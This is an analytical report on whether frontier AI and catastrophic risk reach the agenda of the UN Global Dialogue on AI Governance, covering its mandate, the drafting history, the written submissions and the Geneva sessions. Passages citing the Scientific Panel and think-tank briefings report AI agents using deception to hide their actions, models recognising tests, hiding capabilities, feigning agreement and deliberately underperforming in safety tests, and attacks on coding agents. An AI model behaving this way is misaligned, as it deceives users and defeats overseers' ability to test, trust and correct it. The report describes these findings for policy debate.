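# Frontier AI risk and safety in the agenda of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

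## What the Dialogue is and what its mandate says about safety

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created it in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It covers economic development, human rights, language and culture, access to computing power, and safety. How much attention it can give to severe harm from the most capable AI systems depends first on its mandate, because the chairs must set the agenda within it.

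Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, through misuse of AI or through loss of control. An example of misuse is a small group using an AI system to design and release a dangerous virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers its operators cannot reach. Both dangers are familiar within the UN system. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes unofficial expert talks whose participants called for coordinated global action against both.

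### Origin, participants and the Scientific Panel

The Dialogue began as a proposal from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The group's 2024 report recommended a scientific panel and a universal dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel. Member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. The *Global Digital Compact* acknowledges "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and limits its commitments to "the non-military domain".

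The Compact left the details open, so the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations to settle them in the first half of 2025. The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome without a vote on 26 August as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Dialogue is open to all member states, and to companies, academics, technical bodies and civil society. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue, more than 3,000 participants came to Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries.

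The Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General picked the first 40 from over 2,600 applicants. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a recorded vote of 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members then elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

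The Panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, which it presents at the Dialogue. It may also write briefs on subjects it chooses. The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but cannot recommend what governments should do about it. The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva. The first full draft of the resolution required the chairs of the Dialogue to pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel. The adopted text does not include this step, and governments instead give the Panel their views in the General Assembly, up to twice a year.

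### Paragraph 4

The core of the mandate is paragraph 4. Here the Assembly established the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance. It attached a purpose to this: the discussions are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and much else) and to help close the digital divides between and within countries. Seven topics follow, after the words "including with regard to":

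- the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- capacity gaps, meaning what countries lack in skills, computing power and access;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches, that is, whether different countries' rules, tests and standards can work together without being identical;
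- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Neither frontier AI nor catastrophic risk appears in the list or anywhere else in the resolution. The word "risks" occurs once, in the description of the Panel's work.

The mandate could be read as allowing safety on the agenda only so far as it helps AI serve development. The list of topics could also be attached to the "discussions on artificial intelligence governance" earlier in the sentence, so that each topic stands by itself. UN practice is closer to this second reading, since the UN's FAQ on the Dialogue calls the seven items thematic areas. The word "including" also leaves the list open. Under paragraph 7, the two Co-Chairs of each meeting choose its main topics, and they could probably put frontier AI on the agenda by name without any change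 to the mandate, though they are not obliged to.

The safety topic is broad. The Assembly did not define "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution, and the phrase can cover a diagnostic tool that fails on some patients, a chatbot that leaks personal data and a model that could help an amateur make a weapon. A government could address this item without discussing the third case.

Governments could also discuss frontier risk under two other topics, human oversight and interoperability. Human oversight is more directly related, because loss of control would be a complete failure of oversight. Governments could use the interoperability topic to discuss common safety tests for frontier models or a shared way to report serious incidents. The item on open models is also somewhat relevant, since a developer cannot recall a model's published weights (the numbers that make it work) if someone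 misuses them. But the Assembly worded that item around the *development* of open models, so a delegate who wanted to discuss limits on them would be going against its emphasis.

The preamble limits the resolution, and the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue, to the non-military domain. This excludes autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command and cyber operations by armed forces, which are some of the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Misuse by criminals or terrorists remains in scope, as does loss of control over a commercial system. Dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military ends, are harder to classify. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights and technology group Global Partners Digital, warned that the non-military limit in a June 2025 draft risked excluding many of them. The adopted wording refers to "military purposes" and doesn't mention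 types of system, so a general-purpose frontier model would seem to remain in scope even if an army also buys it, although the army's use of it would not.

### How the text changed in 2025

The first outline and first full draft of the Dialogue's mandate did not list safety among its functions. The outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), listed four: cooperation on AI governance, work on how AI could serve the development goals and human rights, exchange between states and other groups, and interoperability. The full draft, known as the zero draft, followed on 19 March. It added linguistic and cultural diversity but not safety, according to the operative paragraphs that the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced with comments (ICC, 2025).

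The first revision, on 15 May, added safety. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists safety eighth of nine functions. The later versions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* are the second revision, dated 4 June, the third, dated 24 June, and the fourth, dated 17 July.

| Version (2025) | Development goals | Safety item | Military AI |
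|---|---|---|---|
| Elements Paper, 28 February | One function among several | None | No mention |
| Zero draft, 19 March | One function among several | None | No mention in the operative paragraphs |
| First revision, 15 May | One of nine functions, now with the digital divide | Eighth of nine | No mention in CADE's summary |
| Second revision, 4 June | Purpose of the whole platform, with digital divides | First of six topics | Preamble recalls that the Compact covers the non-military domain |
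| Third revision, 24 June | Same | First of seven | Resolution "does not touch" military development or use |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | Same | Limit extended to the activities of Panel and Dialogue |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same | Same | Same |

The decisive draft, dated 4 June, moved safety from near the bottom of the list to the top. It also made the development goals, previously one function among several, the purpose of the entire platform. Safety probably gained little from these changes, because a purpose clause affects how officials read everything beneath it, while first place in a list carries little legal weight. But safety was at least on the list, which it had not been in March.

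After 4 June the safety item did not change, but the item on capacity grew from two words in the second revision, "capacity gaps", to about forty in the third, including references to access to AI applications and to high-performance computing in developing countries. The third revision also added open-source software and open models as a topic, and a paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system. Between the two drafts, Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China, the UN's bloc of developing countries, could not support the text and wanted more help for developing countries. The timing suggests that the additions were meant to win the bloc's support, though the drafts alone cannot prove it.

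At the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for robust capacity-building and full inclusion of developing countries. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-state groups in the Dialogue. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* does not mention safety in its summary of either statement.

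### What the Dialogue can produce

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference. In Geneva that was the AI for Good summit, and in New York it will be a forum on science and technology for the development goals. The two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a Co-Chairs' Summary. Governments do not negotiate this text, which the United Nations describes as a deliberate way to let every country take part on an equal footing. But a government can disregard any sentence it dislikes, and Global Partners Digital's guide to the process, *UN AI Governance*, observes that a summary nobody negotiated has less political weight.

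Only paragraph 8 calls for governments to agree on anything of substance. It says the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The President of the General Assembly has appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs for that meeting. The Assembly did not specify the priority areas, so frontier risk could become one if enough governments press for it and none of the others refuses outright.

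Paragraph 8 was originally more ambitious, and its wording changed more than any other part of the text. The first revision provided for a declaration on AI governance that the General Assembly would adopt. The second reduced this to a chapter on AI in the coming review of the Compact. The third proposed a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). In the fourth, the two ambassadors returned to a declaration, this time to be produced through formal negotiations. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated that version as the final draft under a silence procedure, meaning that it would stand unless a government objected before 1 p.m. the next day. The text that the Assembly adopted in August replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped the declaration.

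The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Dialogue will have met twice by the time of the review. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" use the review to consider and decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Earlier drafts contained a plain instruction to review the two bodies and did not mention their continuation. The Assembly could renew the mandate, rewrite it (for instance, to name frontier AI or to narrow the safety item) or let the Dialogue lapse. It did not settle what happens if it takes no decision. Paragraph 5 provides for yearly meetings that alternate between Geneva and New York, which suggests that the Dialogue would continue, but the Assembly set no date or host conference for any meeting after 2027.

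### From seven topics to four clusters

Because seven topics were too many for two days, the Co-Chairs of the Geneva meeting, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped them into four thematic clusters. One cluster covered the social, economic and other implications of AI. The other three combined capacity gaps with open-source software and open models, human rights with transparency and human oversight, and safety with interoperability. According to the United Nations, the clusters are a practical arrangement based on feedback from member states and do not reopen the seven topics.

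Even so, the grouping could limit discussion of frontier risk. Safety and interoperability belong together if the aim is common testing of advanced models, but a session on safety could also be spent discussing how to make national rules compatible. The cluster's title leans towards compatibility. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* called the cluster "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: responsible and interoperable approaches". The final subtitle, "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", comes directly from the interoperability topic and leaves only the opening phrase to cover safety.

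Human oversight, the topic closest to loss of control, fell under the human rights cluster. Discussion there would more naturally turn to whether people can appeal automated decisions and who is accountable for them than to whether anyone could still shut down a frontier system. The draft programme also scheduled the safety and human rights clusters at the same time, from 10:30 to 12:30 on the second morning, so a small delegation with only one AI specialist would have had to choose between them.

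## What governments and other groups asked for in their written submissions

The Co-Chairs of the Geneva meeting proposed their four clusters while a public consultation on the agenda was still open. The UN had held thematic, regional and online consultations since January 2026, and on 18 March the Co-Chairs also wrote to ask for written submissions. The portal was due to close on 30 April, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's notice *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Some groups dated their submissions 7 or 12 May, so the Co-Chairs probably extended the deadline. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions from organisations and individuals.

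### The form and the result

The form had eleven substantive questions. Ten required short written answers on subjects such as what would make the first Dialogue a success and which voices were missing from AI governance. For the other, respondents could choose up to four of the resolution's seven topics that "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". None of the questions mentioned frontier AI or catastrophic risk, though one let respondents name issues that the seven topics missed.

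The UN announced the result on the opening day in a joint press release, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic and cultural implications of AI. The release gives no percentages or counts for any group, and it doesn't include where governments ranked safety. The meeting's main web page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had no breakdown by group in November 2026.

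Governments probably sent only a small share of the 1,500 submissions, since one from each of the 193 member states would be about 13%. But their ranking matters more for the agenda than anyone else's, because only governments will take part in the 2027 consultations on priority areas. Their ranking also fits the position of the Group of 77 and China, which pressed for more help for developing countries when governments negotiated the mandate.

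### What the ranking can and cannot show

Respondents chose whether to take part, so the result cannot represent the views of all companies, all researchers or the public. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share, so the result does not look like a survey of rich countries. Many respondents in Asia and Africa must therefore have belonged to groups that ranked safety first, but only a ranking by region could show how many chose it themselves.

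The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) sent a single submission for its 25 members, at least three of which also took part in other submissions. The UN has not explained how it added up respondents' choices, so an individual's answer may have counted for as much as the whole coalition's.

The form did not ask respondents to rank the topics either, so the ranking presumably reflects how many ticked each one. Anyone who picked four of the seven at random would include safety 57% of the time. A topic could come first because most respondents included it, even if few considered it the most important. For example, in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations ticked safety and three other topics, then explained that the other three were its priorities and that safety was an umbrella over them.

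The question's wording mixes how urgent a topic is with whether the respondent wants to work on it. A ministry in a country with little computing power has good reason to tick capacity-building, even if its officials think AI-assisted bioweapons are a graver problem. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the result as a split between governments and other groups, and ask which objective should take priority. The published ranking is not detailed enough to show a real conflict, since safety may have come a close second among governments and any respondent could tick both.

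The biggest problem is that the label "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers too many different concerns. Someone worried about hacking, child protection, disinformation or an AI-designed virus would have ticked the same box. The written answers are a better guide to what respondents had in mind.

### What respondents meant by safety

The Institute for Human Rights and Business used safety in something close to the frontier sense. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it warned of large-scale harm "through accidents, malicious use, or loss of control in high-stakes contexts", though "high-stakes contexts" could include a hospital's diagnostic system as well as a frontier model. The institute asked for binding safeguards for companies, including disclosure of risks before deployment, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately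 try to make a system misbehave. It also wanted countries to agree on the conditions for pausing or prohibiting a deployment.

CFG was more specific about frontier AI. It was mainly concerned about the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy" from people to systems whose behaviour is opaque and hard to reverse. It wanted the Dialogue to require frontier developers to submit data on the autonomy and capabilities of their systems, much as companies file financial reports. It also proposed linking the work of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, to UN reporting, and building verification into AI chips so that neutral inspectors could check records of how a developer trained a model. But CFG also gave a lot of space to other subjects, such as freedom of thought and the enforcement of EU digital laws.

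The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society groups, also ticked safety but wanted it to cover different risks (CCG and GNI, 2026). They asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also wanted attention to the exploitation of workers who label training data. This need not mean dropping frontier risks, and the tools they suggested (shared incident reporting, risk assessment and auditing) would work for frontier models as well. But giving other risks more time in a two-hour session on safety would leave less for frontier risks.

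The Global Digital Rights Coalition, to which both organisations belong, said more bluntly that the Dialogue should leave behind the "narrow focus" on AI safety that it saw at past AI summits and deal with harms that people already experience, especially in the Global South. Its examples included labour exploitation in data work, unequal access to education and digital infrastructure, and technology-facilitated violence against women. It contrasted these with "hypothetical future risks". The coalition still supported moratoria on high-risk AI systems to prevent irreversible harm while countries build their capacity to regulate. It also wanted human rights risk assessments to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many applications run.

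CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, said safety matters because people adopt systems they trust. It ticked the safety topic, pointed to the industry's investment in reliability and robustness, and opposed any attempt at binding frameworks. It also proposed a cluster called "AI Safety" that would combine the safety topic with human rights and human oversight. Unlike the Co-Chairs' clusters, this one would have put loss of control and the safety of AI systems in the same session, but that session would have had even more to cover.

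Some respondents who left the safety box empty still raised concerns related to safety. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, explained in *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) why it chose capacity-building, the wider implications of AI, human rights and open-source AI. It also wanted the Dialogue to help countries work towards shared minimum rules for AI, above all on safety and trust. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who also left the safety box empty, wrote in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026) that she wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". But her first marker of success was that the Dialogue should prioritise human accountability for AI and human control of it.

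| Respondent | Safety | Capacity | Implications | Interoperability | Human rights | Oversight | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHRB | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| CFG | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| CCG and GNI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| CCIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| South Centre | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Bryson | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

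These six are far too few to represent the 1,500 submissions. But the four respondents who chose safety each had a different concern in mind, and two of them also chose capacity-building. It would be a mistake to assume that everyone who ticked safety wanted to discuss frontier AI, or that everyone who didn't tick it was against discussing it.

### AI safety organisations

The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance all work on risks from advanced AI. No written submission from any of them appears to be public, but they may well have sent one without publishing it. CCIA, IHRB and CFG posted theirs on their own websites. In the earlier consultation on the Global Digital Compact, the Simon Institute asked for interoperable safety standards that would respect countries' different values and regulations. The Co-Chairs later chose a similar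 pairing of topics for the safety cluster.

On 23 June, two weeks before the Geneva meeting, the Future of Life Institute published a briefing for delegations, *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It contains evidence rather than requests for the agenda, and its safety pages are almost entirely about frontier AI. The institute reported that by May 2026, AI agents could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a human programmer almost 17 hours, up from about ten minutes two years earlier. It also cited 44 documented cases of agents acting against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent used deception to hide what it had done.

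The institute's briefing also covered the other three clusters. It reported that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Delegates who wanted the Dialogue to start with unequal access or present harms could have cited these findings.

### Present harms, unequal access and severe risks

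The main argument for dealing with present harms first is that they already have victims. People can want to protect the children in those images without accepting a contested forecast about future AI systems. In a joint submission with other groups, Global Partners Digital (2026) pointed to mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions, which have spread through gaps in regulation. Governments can also apply existing human rights law to these harms, while experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is and what would prevent it.

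Another argument concerned unequal access, and the South Centre made it in the most detail. Developing countries cannot compete with rich ones for advanced chips, so they rely on voluntary help from outside partners, which can create new forms of dependence. Companies have used their data to train AI models and given little or nothing back. About 1.2 billion people in developing countries will reach working age in the next decade, so AI's effect on jobs could shape these countries' development for a long time. Other groups framed the complaint in terms of power. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* summarises one coalition's view that the current system treats the South mainly as a source of data, labour, energy and raw materials. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed "common but differentiated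 responsibilities" as a basic norm. The phrase comes from climate negotiations, where it means that all countries share a problem but those that contributed most to it should do more.

Capacity also matters for safety. CCG and GNI observed that most countries outside the rich world have limited ability to assess AI risks independently or to check what vendors tell them. A government in that position might be unable to act on a warning about a dangerous model. This is probably the best argument for the governments' ranking, because it holds even if severe risks are likely.

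But wider access to AI can conflict with protection from present harms. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN's assumption that more access is desirable in itself, and ask who benefits from the spread of a "brittle and risky technology". A country that adopts AI faster may also get more surveillance and automated discrimination.

The case for addressing severe risks as well is that they would affect every country, including those with no say over how companies build frontier AI. *The Essential Convergence*, a report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, covers AI-driven cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and irreversible loss of control. It argues that a regulatory failure in one jurisdiction could affect the entire international system. The ICT4Peace Foundation co-hosted the report's launch in Geneva on the day the Dialogue opened. An engineered virus would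 spread beyond the country where it was designed, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. IHRB made a similar point about discrimination and surveillance, noting that the people most exposed to these risks have the least capacity to govern them. So a government that objects to bearing the harms of AI without any control over it has reason to care about catastrophic risk too.

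*The Essential Convergence* also proposes that countries in the Global South use their purchasing, market size and minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep out dangerous models. This could protect them from unsafe products, but it would do much less against a pathogen released elsewhere or an AI system that escaped its developer's control abroad. These countries' safety would still depend on rules in the countries that build frontier AI.

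Some of these risks are more hypothetical than others. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which, by its account, AI did 80 to 90% of the work. There has been no comparable case of irreversible loss of control. *The Essential Convergence* acknowledges that such scenarios remain uncertain, but it points to early signs, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests.

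The two sides are closer than the phrase "hypothetical future risks" suggests. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* records that, after Geneva, civil-society groups asked for a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, as well as bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. Both sides could also support a system for reporting incidents. CCG and GNI wanted shared incident reporting, IHRB wanted mandatory disclosure, and the president of Strategic Foresight Group proposed an international register of dangerous incidents. Governments could set up such a system without first agreeing which harms matter most, but it would be of little use against a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by smaller incidents.

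## What was said in Geneva and what the official summary kept

The UN has put transcripts of the Geneva sessions online, generated by speech-recognition software and each carrying a notice that it is not an official record. Some names are garbled and some phrases are missing, so the transcripts are a better guide to what speakers talked about than to their exact words.

### The opening speeches

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities on the first morning, the first of which was safety. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*. This was a significant addition because the Dialogue's mandate does not mention frontier AI.

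But the call took up only about a quarter of what Guterres said about safety, and the rest concerned children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system a child can reach, stop their systems from producing sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. His other priorities were human rights (introduced in the transcript only with the words "red lines"), capacity and environmental transparency. He announced plans for a Global Fund for AI to build capacity, and asked companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems. He proposed no comparable initiative for frontier baselines.

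Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, recalled that the development of nuclear technology "was purposefully slowed" because of the danger of nuclear weapons, but she did not propose slowing AI.

### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

The Scientific Panel then presented its preliminary report, and its two co-chairs were much more specific about severe risk. Yoshua Bengio said there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws, and that this problem grows as systems become more powerful. On some measures, AI performance has doubled every few months for several years. Bengio saw no sign of a slowdown but said nobody can predict whether the pace will last.

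He also reported that frontier models in tests have deceived people, recognised that they were being tested, hidden their capabilities and pretended to agree with the tester. This makes the tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use. The Panel's working group on the science of AI added that safety checks currently depend on developers' goodwill and on what they choose to reveal. Guterres's common evaluation methods would need to solve both problems to be of much use.

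Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that about three months earlier a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video software FFmpeg. This ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, and Ressa said nobody could guarantee which side would win. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are also targets. The working group on security cited studies in which up to 84% of attacks on deployed coding agents succeeded.

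Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". All 40 members had to agree on it, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence, so its warnings cannot be attributed to a few unusually worried experts. Bengio went further than the report, calling the current path "seriously dangerous", but made clear that this was his own opinion.

Severe risk was only one part of the presentation. Ressa highlighted two other findings: machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", and the death of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversation with a chatbot. Seven working groups contributed to the report, on subjects including jobs, health, farming, democracy and endangered languages. The group that covered loss of control also had to cover bias, energy use and electronic waste.

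### The session on safety

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI took place the next morning and lasted almost three hours. Its transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that the organisers built it mainly around interoperability. A facilitator opened by comparing national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work together through adapters. Both expert panels then discussed how to connect different rules. For example, a speaker from the technology company Infosys said that "transparency" in one international standard means that a model can be explained, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Companies would need to sort out such differences even if nobody were building frontier AI.

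A few people on the platform raised frontier risk. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, co-chaired the session with Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister. Finlay repeated Guterres's call for baselines and wanted precautionary action on the most severe risks. Seema Malhotra, a British minister, said government institutes that test AI are building a shared understanding of frontier risks. A member of the Scientific Panel from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, made perhaps the firmest proposal of the morning, that nobody should be allowed to deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government.

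The co-chairs also gave the floor to people who had signed up to speak, alternating where possible between governments and others. Ten governments and eleven other speakers made statements. In the table below, "yes" means that most of the statement, or its main request, concerned large-scale harm from highly capable AI systems through misuse or loss of control. "Partly" means the speaker raised a danger specific to such systems but mainly discussed something else.

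| Floor speaker | Main subject | Centred on severe risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | Common rules and human accountability in postal services | Partly |
| Latvia | Independent testing, disinformation, small languages | No |
| EY (consultancy) | Compatible rules for companies | No |
| Brazil | Human rights and countries' freedom to regulate | No |
| France | Common practices, children, elections, testing before release | Partly |
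| WITNESS | Deepfakes and trust in information | No |
| Centre for Responsible AI, India | Incident reporting | No |
| South Africa | Development and better-coordinated governance | No |
| Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence | Binding minimum rules | No |
| Japan | The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative | No |
| International Electrotechnical Commission | Technical standards and energy | No |
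| Pakistan | Who defines safety | No |
| Concordia AI | Autonomous AI agents | Yes |
| Bangladesh | Binding rules, bias and an equal voice | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Frontier risks | Yes |
| Australia | Building on existing standards | No |
| UN resident coordinators | National capacity | No |
| Lithuania | Human oversight and cybersecurity | No |
| Global Cities Hub | The role of cities | No |
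| Ethiopia | Compatible rules and the AI divide | No |
| Dubai Cable | Accountability for AI agents | Partly |

Two of the 21 speakers focused mainly on severe risk, and neither represented a government. The clearer example came from the International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment by independent experts for which the UK provides the secretariat. Its lead writer told delegates that frontier risks "cannot be dismissed as speculative concerns". AI systems may make it easier to carry out attacks with biological weapons, and developers understand too little about how they work to be sure that people can correct or stop them. The lead writer also said current methods cannot reliably prevent lesser harms such as deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that this weakness could lead to catastrophic harm as capabilities improve.

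The statement by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is harder to classify. Its speaker warned that AI agents can cause severe harm before a person has time to intervene, and gave energy grids and the food supply as examples of where they might operate. Concordia wanted international red lines, and safety standards that become stricter as agents become more autonomous, as standards for self-driving cars do. It did not mention weapons or describe a catastrophe, so under a stricter rule only the International AI Safety Report would count.

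The three partial cases bring the total to five, just under a quarter of the speakers. France's delegate pointed out that some models have been withdrawn as too dangerous and called for independent evaluation before release, but devoted more of the statement to existing initiatives, young people and elections. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, cited the Panel's finding that nothing guarantees that autonomous agents will follow instructions, but its own concern was who is accountable when a system holds up a parcel at customs. Dubai Cable asked what happens when an agent does something nobody anticipated, though mostly it was interested in how companies assign responsibility.

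The word "catastrophic" occurs only twice in the transcript. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report used it once, and Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, used it to argue that people think of catastrophic risk too readily when they hear the word "safe". In his view, the most widespread harm is already here: people can no longer tell what is real, and politicians can dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. Gregory called this a systemic safety risk because other safeguards depend on reliable information. He has a point, since a government would struggle to respond to an AI-related emergency if the public did not believe the evidence. But authenticating videos would not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

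Pakistan's delegate asked how safety is defined, "by whom, and for whose interest", and objected that a few countries and companies set the standards through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. Pakistan wanted countries to develop safety norms through the UN and to share testing tools, because a country cannot trust a system it cannot assess. These proposals are compatible with work on frontier risk, though a country that wanted to test advanced models would still need developers to give it access.

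At the end of the session, the two co-chairs listed what they had heard. Finlay named five points, including independent testing and disclosure by companies. Bogantes named ten, including incident reporting, rules that can adapt to more autonomous systems, and protection against deepfakes, which was WITNESS's main subject. Some of these measures would be useful against severe risks, but neither co-chair mentioned catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control. Their lists covered the main subject of the International AI Safety Report only by implication.

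### Beyond the safety session

The 21 speakers were not a representative sample of the meeting. They had signed up in advance, and about ten others on the list did not speak, mostly because they were not in the room. The Indian centre's speaker was standing in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time. More than 60 ministers came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and any who wanted to talk about frontier risk may have done so in the separate plenary for governments, held on both days. A different session also dealt with human oversight.

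Aneja and Gupta, who assessed the whole meeting, write that both the Panel's report and the conversations in Geneva acknowledged a growing gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks. This suggests the general concern was more common than the count for one session implies. They also found that participants seldom examined the responsibility of frontier AI companies in a way that could hold anyone to account.

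The Dialogue covered much besides frontier risk. The transcript of the second afternoon's plenary, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, records the launch of an expanded online catalogue of more than 1,000 UN projects on AI, with a new page for training and fellowships. Governments have instructed UN agencies to map their capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report back to the Dialogue. Capacity-building therefore has its own reporting process, while the nearest equivalent for frontier risk is the Scientific Panel's annual report, which also has to cover every other effect of AI. In the government segment that followed the plenary, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said AI would develop "perhaps faster than any of us realize" and called for international cooperation.

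### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their Co-Chairs' Summary. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reproduces them on its page about the Summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development and has wide implications for society, so governments should weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
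- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches", and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four points mentions frontier AI, severe misuse or loss of control, or uses the words "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". The points correspond closely to the four thematic clusters. The last appears to stand for the safety cluster, but it mentions interoperability and omits safety. The omission is striking because safety came first in the mandate's list of topics, in Guterres's speech and in the rankings of most non-governmental groups.

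The four points cover only what the Co-Chairs thought participants were starting to agree on, so the Summary could have dealt with frontier risk elsewhere. CADE's notice about the full document lists much the same recurring themes: divides, capacity, human rights and children, and cooperation. It also mentions the Summary's record of calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The notice is too short to rule out a passage on frontier risk, but it suggests that the subject was not prominent.

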